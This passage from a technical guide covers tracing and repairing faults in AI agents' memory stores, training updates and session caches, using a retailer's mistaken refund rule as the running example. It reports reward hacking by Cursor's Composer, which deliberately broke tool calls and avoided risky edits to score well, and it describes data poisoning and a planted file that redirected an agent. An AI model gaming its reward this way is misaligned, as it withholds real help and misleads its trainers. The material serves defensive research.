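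The difficulty is the size of *H*, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 256 million terabytes at four bytes each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that treats the model's layers separately, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The software still has to compute a gradient for each candidate example, which takes about as much computation as training on it once. Doing this for a model's whole training history would take a huge amount of computation, but it is feasible for the one update that the dating tests identified.

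The estimate itself is less dependable. The formula assumes that training has fully converged and that removing an example moves the parameters only slightly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that for neural networks the estimates often differ from the result of actually retraining without the example. Redundancy is a problem here as well. If forty conversations all mention 45 days, removing any one of them changes very little, so each gets a low score.

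Testing examples in groups avoids this. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for tracing a known misclassification to the planted training data that caused it. The method clusters the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then makes the model unlearn one cluster. If the misclassification persists, that cluster is ruled out. The method keeps splitting and testing the remaining examples to isolate the planted ones. Over 98% of the examples it identified were planted, and it found almost 97% of all the planted examples. It was tested on image and malware classifiers with deliberately planted data, which is an easier problem than tracing a bad habit that a language model has learned from honest conversations.

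Sometimes there may be no harmful examples to find. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on programming tasks they invented. The models' safety scores fell steadily over 200 training steps, and this kind of decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

#### Comparing two checkpoints from the inside

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for can compare the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same unrelated text to a model before and after additional training. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the model's activations while it wrote, the output resembled the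 new training data in format and subject. If the retailer tried this on the checkpoints on either side of the change and got repeated messages about generous returns, it would have a strong hint about what to look for.

The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but each had trained on a single narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace. An update based on a day's customer conversations covers many subjects, so the 45-day rule would probably leave a much fainter trace.

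Persona vectors look for a particular character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted a model to show a trait such as flattery, then to avoid it, and took the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. This difference is a direction, *v*, along which the model's activity moves as the trait becomes stronger. To check training data before using it, they compared each response *y* in the data with the response *y′* that the model would have given to the same prompt:

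Δ*P* = average of [*a*(*y*) − *a*(*y′*)] · *v*

Here *a* is the average activation over a response and *v* has length 1. A high value means that the data show more of the trait than the model already does, so training on them is likely to strengthen it. The researchers concentrated on malice, flattery and making things up. For these traits, the shift that training caused along the vector correlated strongly with the change in behaviour (0.76 to 0.97). The calculation also works on single examples, and it flagged some that a language-model filter had missed.

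The retailer could apply the same check to an update that has already gone wrong, ranking the conversations in the update by how far they pushed the model towards giving customers whatever they asked for. But the retailer would have to suspect that trait first. A persona vector for flattery would be little help in finding a wrong number, because a model can learn one without any change of character.

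### When the reward is at fault

All these methods look for bad examples, but good conversations can also teach a bad lesson if the program that scores them is wrong. In the best-documented cases in a deployed product, Cursor's coding model, Composer, twice learned to score well without helping users. As Jackson and colleagues explain, each training cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns the users' reactions into rewards. The software uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, and the new version has to pass a set of tests before release.

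The first involved tool calls. Cursor's software dropped examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a broken call gets no score because its example is dropped from the training data. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely without discouraging broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

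Searching the training data for the examples responsible would not have found this cause, because Cursor had discarded the relevant examples. An investigator would have had to read the code that prepared the data, or compare the number of broken calls in live sessions with the number in the training set.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer could lose points for a bad edit but not for asking a question, so it began to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever discouraged further questions, and the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor found the problem by monitoring that share, and changed the reward function until the share was stable. It has not published the new formula.

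Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when a model isn't helping, whereas a simulated test just records a higher score. That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for the clarifying questions, since a polite question rarely annoys anyone the first time. Cursor judges new versions partly by how often the model's edits survive in the user's code, so a model that edits only when it is sure could improve on that measure while doing less work. Counting how often the model did its job exposed the habit, and the retailer could similarly count refunds approved, refunds refused and conversations passed to staff.

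To confirm a suspected reward fault, the operator can train two copies from the same checkpoint on the same sessions, one with the old scoring code and one with the corrected code. Each copy's data preparation has to match its scoring code, because Cursor's first fault was in the data preparation.

### What counts as an established cause

The retailer can call something the cause if the behaviour stops when it is removed and returns when it is restored. People often skip restoring it because the fault has gone, but several things may have changed at once. If the model's provider released an update on the afternoon the retailer deleted the note, the update could be what stopped the wrong refunds. The retailer could check this within minutes by putting the note back into an isolated copy of the agent and doing as many runs as the dating tests used. If the note was the cause, the failure rate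 should return to about its old level.

*VERSE* applies a similar caution to repairs, counting one only if a second replay also succeeds.

The published cases meet this standard to different degrees. Mao and colleagues ran the same agents with and without malicious tasks, and Noor and Jiang ran theirs with and without the one successful attack, so both have good evidence of a cause. Shao and colleagues inferred their explanation of the collapse at round 60 from the logs just before it. To establish that explanation, someone would need to replay the run from round 50 with and without the refund. Cursor did the removal half of the test when it corrected its reward. It would have no reason to restore the faulty reward in a live product, but it could do so on a copy.

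If the change is in the model's weights, each half of the test requires a training run, preferably repeated with different random seeds. If that is too expensive, the operator should record a high influence score or a suggestive difference between checkpoints as an unconfirmed lead. Switching off learning from that kind of data until someone can run the test is safer than assuming the lead is right.

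More than one cause can meet the standard. The supervisor's decision meets it as well as the note does, because the agent would never have written the rule if the supervisor hadn't allowed the late return. But the retailer wants its staff to be able to make exceptions, so it should change the cause it can do without, which is probably the instruction that tells the agent how to write notes. It can then replay the original ticket with a new instruction, for example to record who allowed an exception and for which order, and check whether the agent writes an accurate note and keeps quoting 30 days.

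## Rolling back or repairing the memory store

The retailer has found the note behind the 45-day rule and knows the day the agent wrote it. It can restore the whole memory store to a version from before that day, or remove the note and whatever came from it and keep the rest. Neither option affects a chat that is already open, because that session has its own copy of what it read. Reversing changes to prompts and tools requires separate saved values or undo programs.

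### Restoring a whole earlier version

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a memory service with version control, built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK). Each write to memory triggers four operations, which succeed or fail together:

1. The software appends the write to an event log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the entire memory.
3. It stores a short description of what changed, with the time and session.
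4. It moves a pointer, called HEAD, to the new version.

The agent can read only the version that HEAD points to. To roll back, the software loads an older snapshot and moves HEAD to it. The agent then can't read memories saved after that snapshot, so nobody has to tell it to ignore them. Saving a full snapshot at every write takes more storage than keeping only the log, but the software doesn't have to replay the log to restore a version.

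A rollback also deletes every later version, because ChronoMem keeps its history as a single line without branches. The retailer should therefore copy the store first, or it will lose the evidence of the fault. If the agent finds memories through a separate search index, the software updates that index after the restore but doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed, so the operator should check that the index matches the restored store. Each user of each application also has a separate history, so a fault that had spread into 200 customers' memories would need 200 rollbacks.

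#### Matching an "undo" request to a version

ChronoMem also accepts requests in plain language, such as "undo what you learned about late returns". It compares the request with the descriptions of past changes in two ways, by shared words and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then combines the two rankings:

score(*v*) = 1/(60 + word rank of *v*) + 1/(60 + meaning rank of *v*)

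A version ranked third by both words and meaning scores 2/63 = 0.0317. This is slightly higher than the score for a version ranked first by words and tenth by meaning, which is 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A separate model then reorders the best candidates.

This picks the wrong version most of the time. On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, the right version came first for 20.5% of requests and was among the top five for 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, which has frequent updates, it came first for 33.4% according to the results table and 39.4% according to the text. If the chosen version is even one write too late, the fault may remain. An operator who already knows when the change happened should restore by version number instead, which brings back exactly that version.

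To test behaviour after a rollback, Su and colleagues ran an agent through a whole conversation, asked it to go back to an earlier point, and then asked questions that it should answer as if the rest had never happened. These are the scores, out of 100, for the model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, memory unchanged | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Instruction plus the whole history | 19.3 | 21.3 |
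| Search for relevant old memories | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 |

Across three models, ChronoMem beat the best alternative by an average of about 10 percentage points on questions and summaries together. The gain was larger for questions (7 to 21 points) than for summaries (2 to 6). These scores include the many cases in which ChronoMem chose the wrong version. Neighbouring versions differ by only one write, so a version close to the right one can probably still answer most questions. All three models are small and old, and a newer one might be better at ignoring what it has seen. But an instruction alone never scored above 3 on the questions, so adding a line to the prompt probably would not fix the refund rule.

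Commercial toolkits have undo functions too, but most restore less:

| Tool | What it restores | How the user chooses the point |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | One user's whole long-term memory | Version number or plain language |
| Google's Vertex AI Memory Revisions | One memory record | Revision number |
| ADK session rewind | One session's state and files | A point in the session |
| OpenAI Agents SDK sessions | Recent items in a conversation | Removing items from the end |

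Restoring a single record's earlier revision is enough when one edit went wrong and nothing has used it since. The retailer could restore the refund rule's earlier text this way, but would still have to find and fix each summary that repeats the 45-day figure. Rewinding a session wouldn't change long-term memory.

### Repairing only what the fault reached

Selective repair traces the fault through the provenance records. In Wang and colleagues' method, the operator supplies the failed session and a list of faulty memories, *F*. The software then works in five stages.

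The software first builds a graph of user messages, agent steps and memory records, with arrows from each source to whatever used it. One arrow might run from a memory to a claim it supported, and another from that claim to an answer. The software reads these links from the log and does not infer missing ones.

Next, it follows the arrows forward to find everything the fault may have affected:

*A* = ⋃ Reach(*r*(*m*)), for every *m* in *F*

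Here *r*(*m*) is the step that wrote the faulty memory *m*, or that should have replaced it. If the log has no such step, *r*(*m*) is *m* itself. Reach means the starting point and everything the arrows lead to from it. An item that merely came later in the session doesn't count.

Following links is safer than searching for similar text. *PACMI* (2026), which describes another system for tracing outdated memories, points out that a record can closely resemble a faulty one without depending on it. Deleting every result of a search for "45 days" might also remove a correct note about a 45-day warranty.

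The third stage keeps items that have other support. A claim, plan, answer or memory update *v* passes if at least one of its direct sources is sound:

Supported(*v*) ⇔ some direct source *p* of *v* is outside *F* ∪ *A* and is not a user message

User messages don't count here because they prompt a step but don't confirm its conclusion. For a derived memory, the software searches further back for a chain of sources leading to a user message, an unaffected tool result or an original memory.

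In the fourth stage, the software deletes the memories in *F* and quarantines unsupported memories derived from them. Investigators can read the quarantined memories, but the agent can't. The software quarantines a memory only if that memory repeats a specific detail of the fault, such as a number or date, that appears in no sound memory. Finally, it replays the affected steps that the last answer depends on, in their original order, using the repaired store.

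Replay can require new tool calls. In one test case, a shopping agent had to find the cheapest seller. A faulty memory put one shop's price at $88.67, so the agent chose a rival at $66.95. Deleting the memory left the agent without a price to compare, so the software also reran the price lookup, which showed that the first shop charged $63.99. None of the six alternatives the team tested got this case right.

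#### A worked comparison

Suppose a store holds 1,000 records, each added by a separate write, and record 600 is faulty. The agent later derived five records from it. Two of these also have independent support, while the other three repeat the faulty detail.

| | Whole rollback | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Records removed | 401 (600 to 1,000) | 4 (record 600 and three derived from it) |
| Records kept from write 600 onwards | 0 | 397 |
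| Records left in the store | 599 | 996 |

Rollback discards 397 records that selective repair would keep. But if the log had lost the link between record 600 and one of the three bad records, selective repair would leave that bad record in use, and nothing in the repair would reveal the mistake. Rollback would still remove it, because it was written after record 600.

The support check can also keep a record that is wrong. Suppose the retailer's agent noted that a customer could return headphones bought 38 days ago, based on the correct order history and the incorrect 45-day rule. The note would pass the check and stay in the store because the order history is a sound source. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this check and found that it missed errors in conclusions that depended on several inputs all being correct. A stricter check would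 test whether the remaining sources justify the whole record.

### What a narrow replay leaves behind

Wang and colleagues' method gave more correct answers than the rival method, which lets a language model decide what to repair, and it made 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the team reused the repaired stores, the failure returned in more of its recovered cases than in the rival's. The team then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

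| Version | Right answer | Recurrence | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| No support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.5 |
| No planning rules | 71.3% | 43.0% | 9.2 |
| Replay of every repeatable step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| Language model decides | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |

Replaying everything cut recurrence to about a quarter of its former rate but took four times as many calls. The full method reruns only the steps the last answer needs. It marks other affected steps as invalid without rerunning them, so any correct memory they should have written is never stored. The first answer can still be right because the rest of the conversation is available. The recurrence test repeats the question in a new session that has only the repaired store, where a missing fact counts as a failure, just as a wrong one does.

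The results for different kinds of fault fit this explanation. By the paper's percentages, 25 of the 34 recurrences involved stale memories, where an update had failed and the old record stayed active. Deleting the old record doesn't create the new one. There were no recurrences among recovered cases in which someone had planted a false value.

The gap in recurrence may also depend on the model. The main tests used GPT-4o. The method had less recurrence than its rival with two newer models, Gemini-3.6-Flash (9.1% against 10.8%) and Qwen3.6-27B (6.1% against 19.6%). Each result comes from a single run.

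The tests also provide little evidence about quarantine. Of the 143 derived memories that the method considered, 141 passed the support check, and none were quarantined. The benchmark mostly measured how well the method deleted known faults and regenerated what they had spoiled. The retailer, with one bad note copied into dozens of summaries, would depend much more on quarantine, which remains untested.

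### Withdrawing everything first

Wang and colleagues' method leaves a derived record in service unless it finds a reason to remove it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that instead begins by withdrawing the faulty record and every record derived from it, directly or through others. The system then tries to build replacements from sound sources. It puts a replacement into service only if the replacement and everything it relies on have passed their tests.

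Since each repair costs something, the software chooses the set of repairs with the highest total of

*w*ᵢ − *λc*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the value of repair *i*, *c*ᵢ is its cost and *λ* is how heavily the operator weighs cost. At the paper's setting of *λ* = 0.3, a repair with value 1 and cost 2 adds 0.4 to the total. One with value 1 and cost 5 subtracts 0.5, so the software selects it only if enough worthwhile repairs depend on it. A standard graph algorithm, the minimum cut, finds the best set exactly.

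Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems after a source record had been deleted, corrected or moved to a new interface. Those systems left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items in service. MemoRepair left none, and its design guarantees this if the provenance records are complete. It restored 91 to 94% as many items as attempting every repair did, at 57 to 76% of the cost.

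However, even attempting every repair restored at most 48.8% of the descendants that seemed repairable. For deletions in one of the two test sets, it restored only 5.5%, because most of the records needed the deleted source. If the retailer used this system, its agent would probably know noticeably less for a while.

Replacements need thorough tests. Checking only a replacement's format let through 88.6% of the bad ones, and checking only its performance on tasks let through 29.8%. The two checks caught different errors, and the full set of checks let none through.

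#### How complete must the provenance be?

A single missing link can hide a whole chain of records. When Zhao and colleagues deleted links at random, the share of affected items that stayed in service rose quickly:

| Links lost | Affected items still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Chae and colleagues argue that many descendants don't need repair. The figures above count every descendant as a problem, which makes selective repair look hopeless for most real logs. But if a shop offers free delivery both to members and on large orders, a customer with a large order still qualifies after the agent learns that they aren't a member. In a simulated supply chain where six of 24 starting facts were wrong, only about a quarter of the descendants were wrong after those facts were corrected.

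Accuracy on later questions was 90.7% when the source was corrected but an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed as well.

The team then asked a language model to record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, these links reached about half of all descendants but 95 to 100% of the wrong ones. Random links, equal in number and overall accuracy, reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The useful links nearly always included what the team calls a certificate, a set of sources that settles the conclusion regardless of the others, so the conclusion stands as long as nothing in that set changes. If something in it does change, the agent still needs all the sources to work out the new conclusion.

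So a log can safely omit sources that made no difference, but losing links at random is dangerous. The saving also depends on the kind of memory. When each conclusion came from a single chain of lookups, 94 to 100% of the affected descendants changed and needed repair. The 45-day figure spread in much the same way, since each summary copied it. To record the links, the main model used about 100,000 tokens per simulated episode, while the smaller set of repairs saved about 2,500 at most.

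#### When repair has to fall back on rollback

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) combines the two approaches. The software withdraws everything derived from a suspicious source, then replays only the steps that wrote to memory, using cleaned inputs. If it can't clean the inputs, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything since.

In the live version of one test, an agent read a planted file telling it to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. It saved both that instruction and a correct note about the traveller's expense category. The repair withdrew four records and replayed two writes. Afterwards the agent used the public policy again and still remembered the category.

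On eight simulated task chains, selective replay and plain rollback both stopped the attack and kept 75% of the useful memory. When the agent stored separate records, selective replay took 9 model calls and rollback took 17. The follow-up tasks needed 8 calls even with no repair, so selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. Withdrawing the records without replay kept none of the useful memory.

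The saving disappeared when the agent kept a single running summary. Each version was written from the one before, so the fault carried forward and the software had to resort to rollback every time. This is a good reason to store memories as separate records. The evidence is slight, because the main tests used a fixed program instead of a language model and there were only six live repairs, though all six succeeded.

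### Weakening suspicious records

All these methods need somebody to identify the fault first. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a defence against planted memories that needs neither a diagnosis nor provenance. DREAM gives each record a weight from 0 to 1 and multiplies the record's search score by it, so a record with a low weight rarely reaches the agent.

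To find suspects, the software adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and measures how well the record holds up. Planted records tend to be less stable. A record that scores well below the average becomes more suspect, and its weight *w* shrinks at each cycle:

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) × exp(−*λ*), with *λ* = *λ*₀(1 + *ks*)(1 − *c*)

Here *s* is how suspect the record is and *c* is how useful it has proved, both from 0 to 1. *λ*₀ and *k* are settings. With *λ*₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 10, a record with *s* = 0.5 and no record of usefulness has *λ* = 2.4, so one cycle cuts its weight from 1 to 0.09. Stable, useful records move back towards 1:

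*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + *α*(1 − *w*(*t*))

Liu and colleagues tested this on a GPT-5.4-mini agent that answers questions about medical records. An attack that had always worked then succeeded 2.14% of the time on one set of records and never on another. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0% on the first set and from 54.6% to 62.3% on the second.

DREAM would probably not catch the retailer's fault. It assumes that bad records are few and react unusually to noise, whereas the 45-day rule is an ordinary sentence that dozens of other records repeat. It could also weaken good memories, because even a stable record fades if it hasn't proved useful enough, which is a problem for an agent whose most valuable lessons are one-offs. Accuracy also depends on the settings. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranged from 61.2% with the best settings to 32.4% when *k* was too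 high. The method makes more sense as a standing defence against planted records than as a repair for a known fault.

### Why marking a record invalid is not enough

Many memory systems keep an outdated record and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history and seems to offer the retailer an easy fix. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such marks have any effect. They loaded five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) with a cancelled policy and its replacement, then asked an agent an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one didn't. They tested nine scenarios on nine models, with ten trials of each pair.

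None of the systems enforced cancellations in every case, and they failed in three ways:

- When the new policy arrived as ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and never recorded that one had replaced the other.
- Zep recorded some cancellations but didn't pass the mark on to the application.
- Graphiti recorded the mark and showed it to the application, but returned the cancelled policy anyway. So did mem0 when the team switched off a filter that is on by default.

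In the tests on Graphiti and mem0 without its filter, the cancelled policy was always the top search result. Agents followed it in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and more capable models did no better. The search software passed on only the text of the two policies, so the models could not tell which was current. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute.

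| Protection | Trials in which the agent followed the cancelled policy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes marked records from search results | 0% |

The retailer should therefore make sure that its memory software applies the filter to every search by every agent. Having a second agent check the first is no substitute for the filter. When one agent followed a cancelled policy, a second agent that looked up the policy's requirements in the same store made the same mistake 96.3% of the time.

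Even the filter fails once an agent has saved a conclusion based on the old policy, because the conclusion is a new, unmarked record. When the team wrote such conclusions directly into Graphiti, later agents acted unsafely in 71.6 to 83.1% of runs with the filter on. When the conclusions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, which discarded most of them, later agents did so in 7.5 to 12.8% of runs. The retailer's agent has been saving such conclusions for six weeks, so marking the original note would leave most of the problem unfixed.

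#### A guard between the agent and its memory

The team built a guard for systems without a reliable filter. It checks search results before the agent sees them. It first removes any record marked as cancelled. Then it looks for pairs of records that share a subject but conflict, for example by giving different numbers, and withholds the older record in each pair. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version relied on the order of the search results instead. On one system, it withheld the current policy every time and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100%.

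The guard matched the filter wherever marks were available. Without marks, it stopped every unsafe action on mem0 but caught only 4 of 14 cancelled records on Zep, which splits a policy into several pieces. When the policies arrived as ordinary text, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records across the systems.

For the retailer, the guard could make things worse. The mistaken 45-day rule is newer than the correct 30-day policy, so the guard would hide the correct one. The guard would help only after the retailer saved the 30-day policy again with a later date.

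### Which repair to choose

The choice between rolling back the memory store and repairing it depends on how precisely the operator has located the fault, how complete the provenance records are, and how much good learning a rollback would discard.

| What the operator knows | Good learning since the fault | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty records, with reliable provenance | A lot | Selective repair |
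| The date of the fault, but with gaps in the provenance | A lot | Rollback, then readmit later records whose sources are sound |
| The date of the fault | Little | Rollback |
| Neither the records nor the date | Any amount | Run the known-good baseline and keep investigating |

Readmitting records after a rollback takes more work than selective repair, but it is safer when a record's history is incomplete. In that case, selective repair may leave a bad record in the store, where it may go unnoticed for another six weeks. Readmission would instead leave out a good record, which the operator can usually add later.

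The operator can roughly check whether the provenance is good enough by comparing the trace with a text search. If the retailer searches for "45 days" and finds records that the trace didn't reach, each is either unrelated to the fault, like the warranty note, or evidence of a missing link. More than one or two missing links would be a reason to choose rollback. This check works only for faults with recognisable wording.

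If the links are reliable, selective repair suits the retailer, because it knows which note was wrong and would otherwise lose six weeks of learning. It should delete the note and rebuild the merged rule from the other source notes. A customer summary stating that the agent quoted 45 days is true, and staff may need it if that customer asks for the promised refund. The retailer can keep the summary and add that the figure was a mistake.

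The replay should be broad, since a narrow one could fail to write some corrected memories. A broad replay takes 24 model calls per case instead of about 6, but still costs little compared with a second round of wrong refunds.

The agent may not need to remember the refund window. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compares repairing memories with rereading the current records, and rereading was cheaper than every memory system tested when the records were short. A returns policy is usually short, so the agent could look it up each time and save its memory for things that aren't written down elsewhere.

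## Clearing the running session

The retailer's memory store is clean, but the agent is still talking to customers who wrote in before the repair. In one of these chats, the agent loaded the 45-day rule, told the customer that a return on day 40 was fine, and planned a refund. The software then summarized the older messages, and the summary includes the 45-day figure. The rule also affects the KV cache, because the model computed every later entry with the rule in its context.

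The retailer could close the chat and start a new one from the clean store. A customer who has typed three lines would lose little, but an agent two weeks into a job would lose all its progress. Yao and colleagues worked out how much of such a session an operator can keep.

### The session and its twin

They treat a session as a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a customer's message, a stored memory or a tool result, and its state changes:

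*R*(*t*) = *F*(*R*(*t* − 1), *o*(*t*))

Here *o*(*t*) is the input at step *t*, and *R*(*t*) is the session's state after that step, including the KV cache, working notes and plans not yet carried out. *F* is the combined effect of the model and its harness. The session starts in state *R*(0) and has reached step *T* when the operator decides to repair it.

Suppose the faulty item *z* arrives at step *τ*. The hypothetical twin also starts in *R*(0) but never receives *z*:

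*R*′(*t*) = *F*(*R*′(*t* − 1), *o*′(*t*))

where *o*′(*τ*) is *o*(*τ*) without *z*, and *o*′(*t*) = *o*(*t*) at every other step. A repair is exact if it turns *R*(*T*) into *R*′(*T*). If the model's output is partly random, the repaired session only has to behave with nearly the same probabilities as the twin.

The two sessions start from the same state and receive the same inputs up to step *τ* − 1, so their states are identical up to that step. The operator can keep that part of the real session as it is.

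Nothing in the session from step *τ* onwards is safe to keep, because each step reads the whole state that the previous step left. A later exchange about a delivery address may have had nothing to do with the refund rule, but proving that would require tracing which parts of the state influenced each word. In a memory store, by contrast, a log can show that one record never drew on another.

An operator can get the twin's final state only by loading a saved state or by running *F*. The saved states from step *τ* onwards belong to the wrong history, so in the worst case the operator has to run every step from *τ* to *T* again. The number of steps is:

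*T* − *τ* + 1

In a session of 200 steps, the cost depends heavily on when the fault arrived:

| Fault enters at | Steps kept | Steps replayed | Steps in a full restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 180 | 179 | 21 | 200 |
| Step 20 | 19 | 181 | 200 |

Many agents load their memories when a session opens. If the agent loaded the 45-day rule then, *τ* is close to 1 and replay saves almost nothing. Replay saves much more when the agent picks up the fault late, for example through a memory search in the middle of a long job.

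To roll back the session, the software truncates the KV cache just before the faulty item. A checkpoint stores only the cut position and a few references, so the software can save one at every turn. If the nearest checkpoint is older than necessary, the replay takes longer but is just as exact.

The formula counts steps, not computing time. A model processes recorded text much faster than it generates new text, and a customer's old messages only need processing. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a full restart recomputed 1,235 tokens on average. Reusing the cache for the clean part reduced this to 202, and their method reduced it to 133. The last reduction depended on knowing which later turns the faulty item had not influenced, which would be hard to establish in a real session.

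### Three assumptions

The proof that replay reproduces the twin depends on three conditions:

1. The model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
2. Apart from the faulty item, the twin would have received the same inputs.
3. The agent has done nothing lasting outside the session since the fault, so its tools can run again from a saved environment.

Real systems often fail to meet the first condition, even with randomness switched off. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the grouping changes how numbers are rounded. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, compared fault-free runs and found that grouping alone changed the output from the 30th token onward, even though the model read identical cached values. A setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the grouping removed the difference.

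This is probably the least serious problem. When Yao and colleagues allowed random output but gave the replay and the twin the same random seeds, the two matched token for token in all 450 trials. With different seeds, the researchers detected no difference beyond the twin's own variation.

The second condition fails as soon as a person replies to a wrong answer, because the recorded reply won't fit the corrected answer. The retailer should stop the replay before that reply and have the agent correct its earlier answer in the live chat.

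The third condition fails if the agent has already paid the refund. No amount of recomputation will bring the money back.

### What happens without a replay

Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler methods on 280 test sessions. In each session, the agent received an item it later had to forget, such as a home address, and used it in an answer and sometimes in a summary or plan. They then gave the agent a task and checked its answer, tool calls and new memories for the item. In some sessions, they also asked six probing questions, such as what the agent had been told to forget.

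In a separate test of behaviour, a user asked the agent to avoid one of two similar providers and then withdrew the request. The last column shows how often the agent still avoided that provider.

| Method | Item appeared in the task | Item appeared under probing | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
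| Instruct the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Redact the original item | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay from before the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Restart without the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The ranges cover three sets of tests. Deleting the memory record made no difference in any of them. Instructing the agent to forget the item looked much more effective, but only until the agent was asked probing questions, because the item was still in the session.

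Redaction failed because the model had already paraphrased the item in its own summary. The 80% figure overstates the effect somewhat, since an agent that had never seen the request avoided that provider 32% of the time. But the agent never mentioned the withdrawn request in this test, so a search of its output would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers supplied the exact brand name and removed it from every part of the transcript, including the summary, the rate fell to 35%. Removing exact text does not work for a preference that the model can express in many ways.

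After only the item's own entries were deleted from the KV cache, the item still appeared in up to 93% of sessions. The deletion also moved the agent's actions further from the twin's than doing nothing did, because the remaining entries were no longer consistent with each other.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model. Replay also removed the item with two other small models. A stronger model might more reliably follow an instruction to forget the item, but the item would still be in the session.

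### When the cache outlives the transcript

An operator can delete all the faulty text from the transcript and still leave its effects in the KV cache. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with an agent that had to send a confidential file to an approved recipient. The application rejected a part of the conversation that named someone else and deleted it from the transcript, but kept the cache to save time.

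Zhang and Yang then gave two copies of the agent the same text at the moment of decision. One used the retained cache and the other used a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. Across seven open models and nine versions of the test, the retained cache made the agent send the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, while the rebuilt cache never did. The errors also stopped when they replaced only the wrong name with neutral text of the same length, so the name itself was responsible.

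Of the seven models, two failed in all nine versions and three never failed, but all seven had the stale cache. A model that ignored it here might act on it with a different prompt.

The rollback feature in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, restored the transcript correctly but had no control over the cache, and 25 of 45 cases still failed. Telling the agent to ignore rejected content reduced the failures to 14 of 45 but did not eliminate them, because nothing in the cache marks which entries came from the rejected part.

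Three repairs worked in every case: rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript, cutting it back to the last undamaged position, and loading a copy saved before the fault. Clearing the whole server's cache also works, but it slows the service for every other user. Zhang and Yang estimate that this would add about 6.5 seconds of delay in total on a server shared by 64 users, compared with 0.1 seconds for repairing one session.

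Whether an operator needs such a repair depends on how the serving software finds cached results:

| Serving design | Can deleted text stay in use? |
|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang prefix caches | No |
| Full recomputation from the transcript at every turn | No |
| llama.cpp server | Only if the application saves and reloads a session's cache |
| Hugging Face Transformers with a cache carried between turns | Yes |
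| LangGraph rollback combined with a carried-over cache | Yes |
| Hidden caches at commercial providers | Unknown |

vLLM and SGLang are exempt because they look up cached results by the text of each new request. Once the application has removed the wrong name, no request contains it, so the software can't match the old entries. This protects only against deleted text. Zhang and colleagues found another fault when vLLM used LMCache, a separate cache store. After an interrupted load, vLLM still listed entries that the software had never written. Under one of two failure settings, a second customer's session read them and produced a tool call naming the first customer in all ten runs. The test did not execute the calls.

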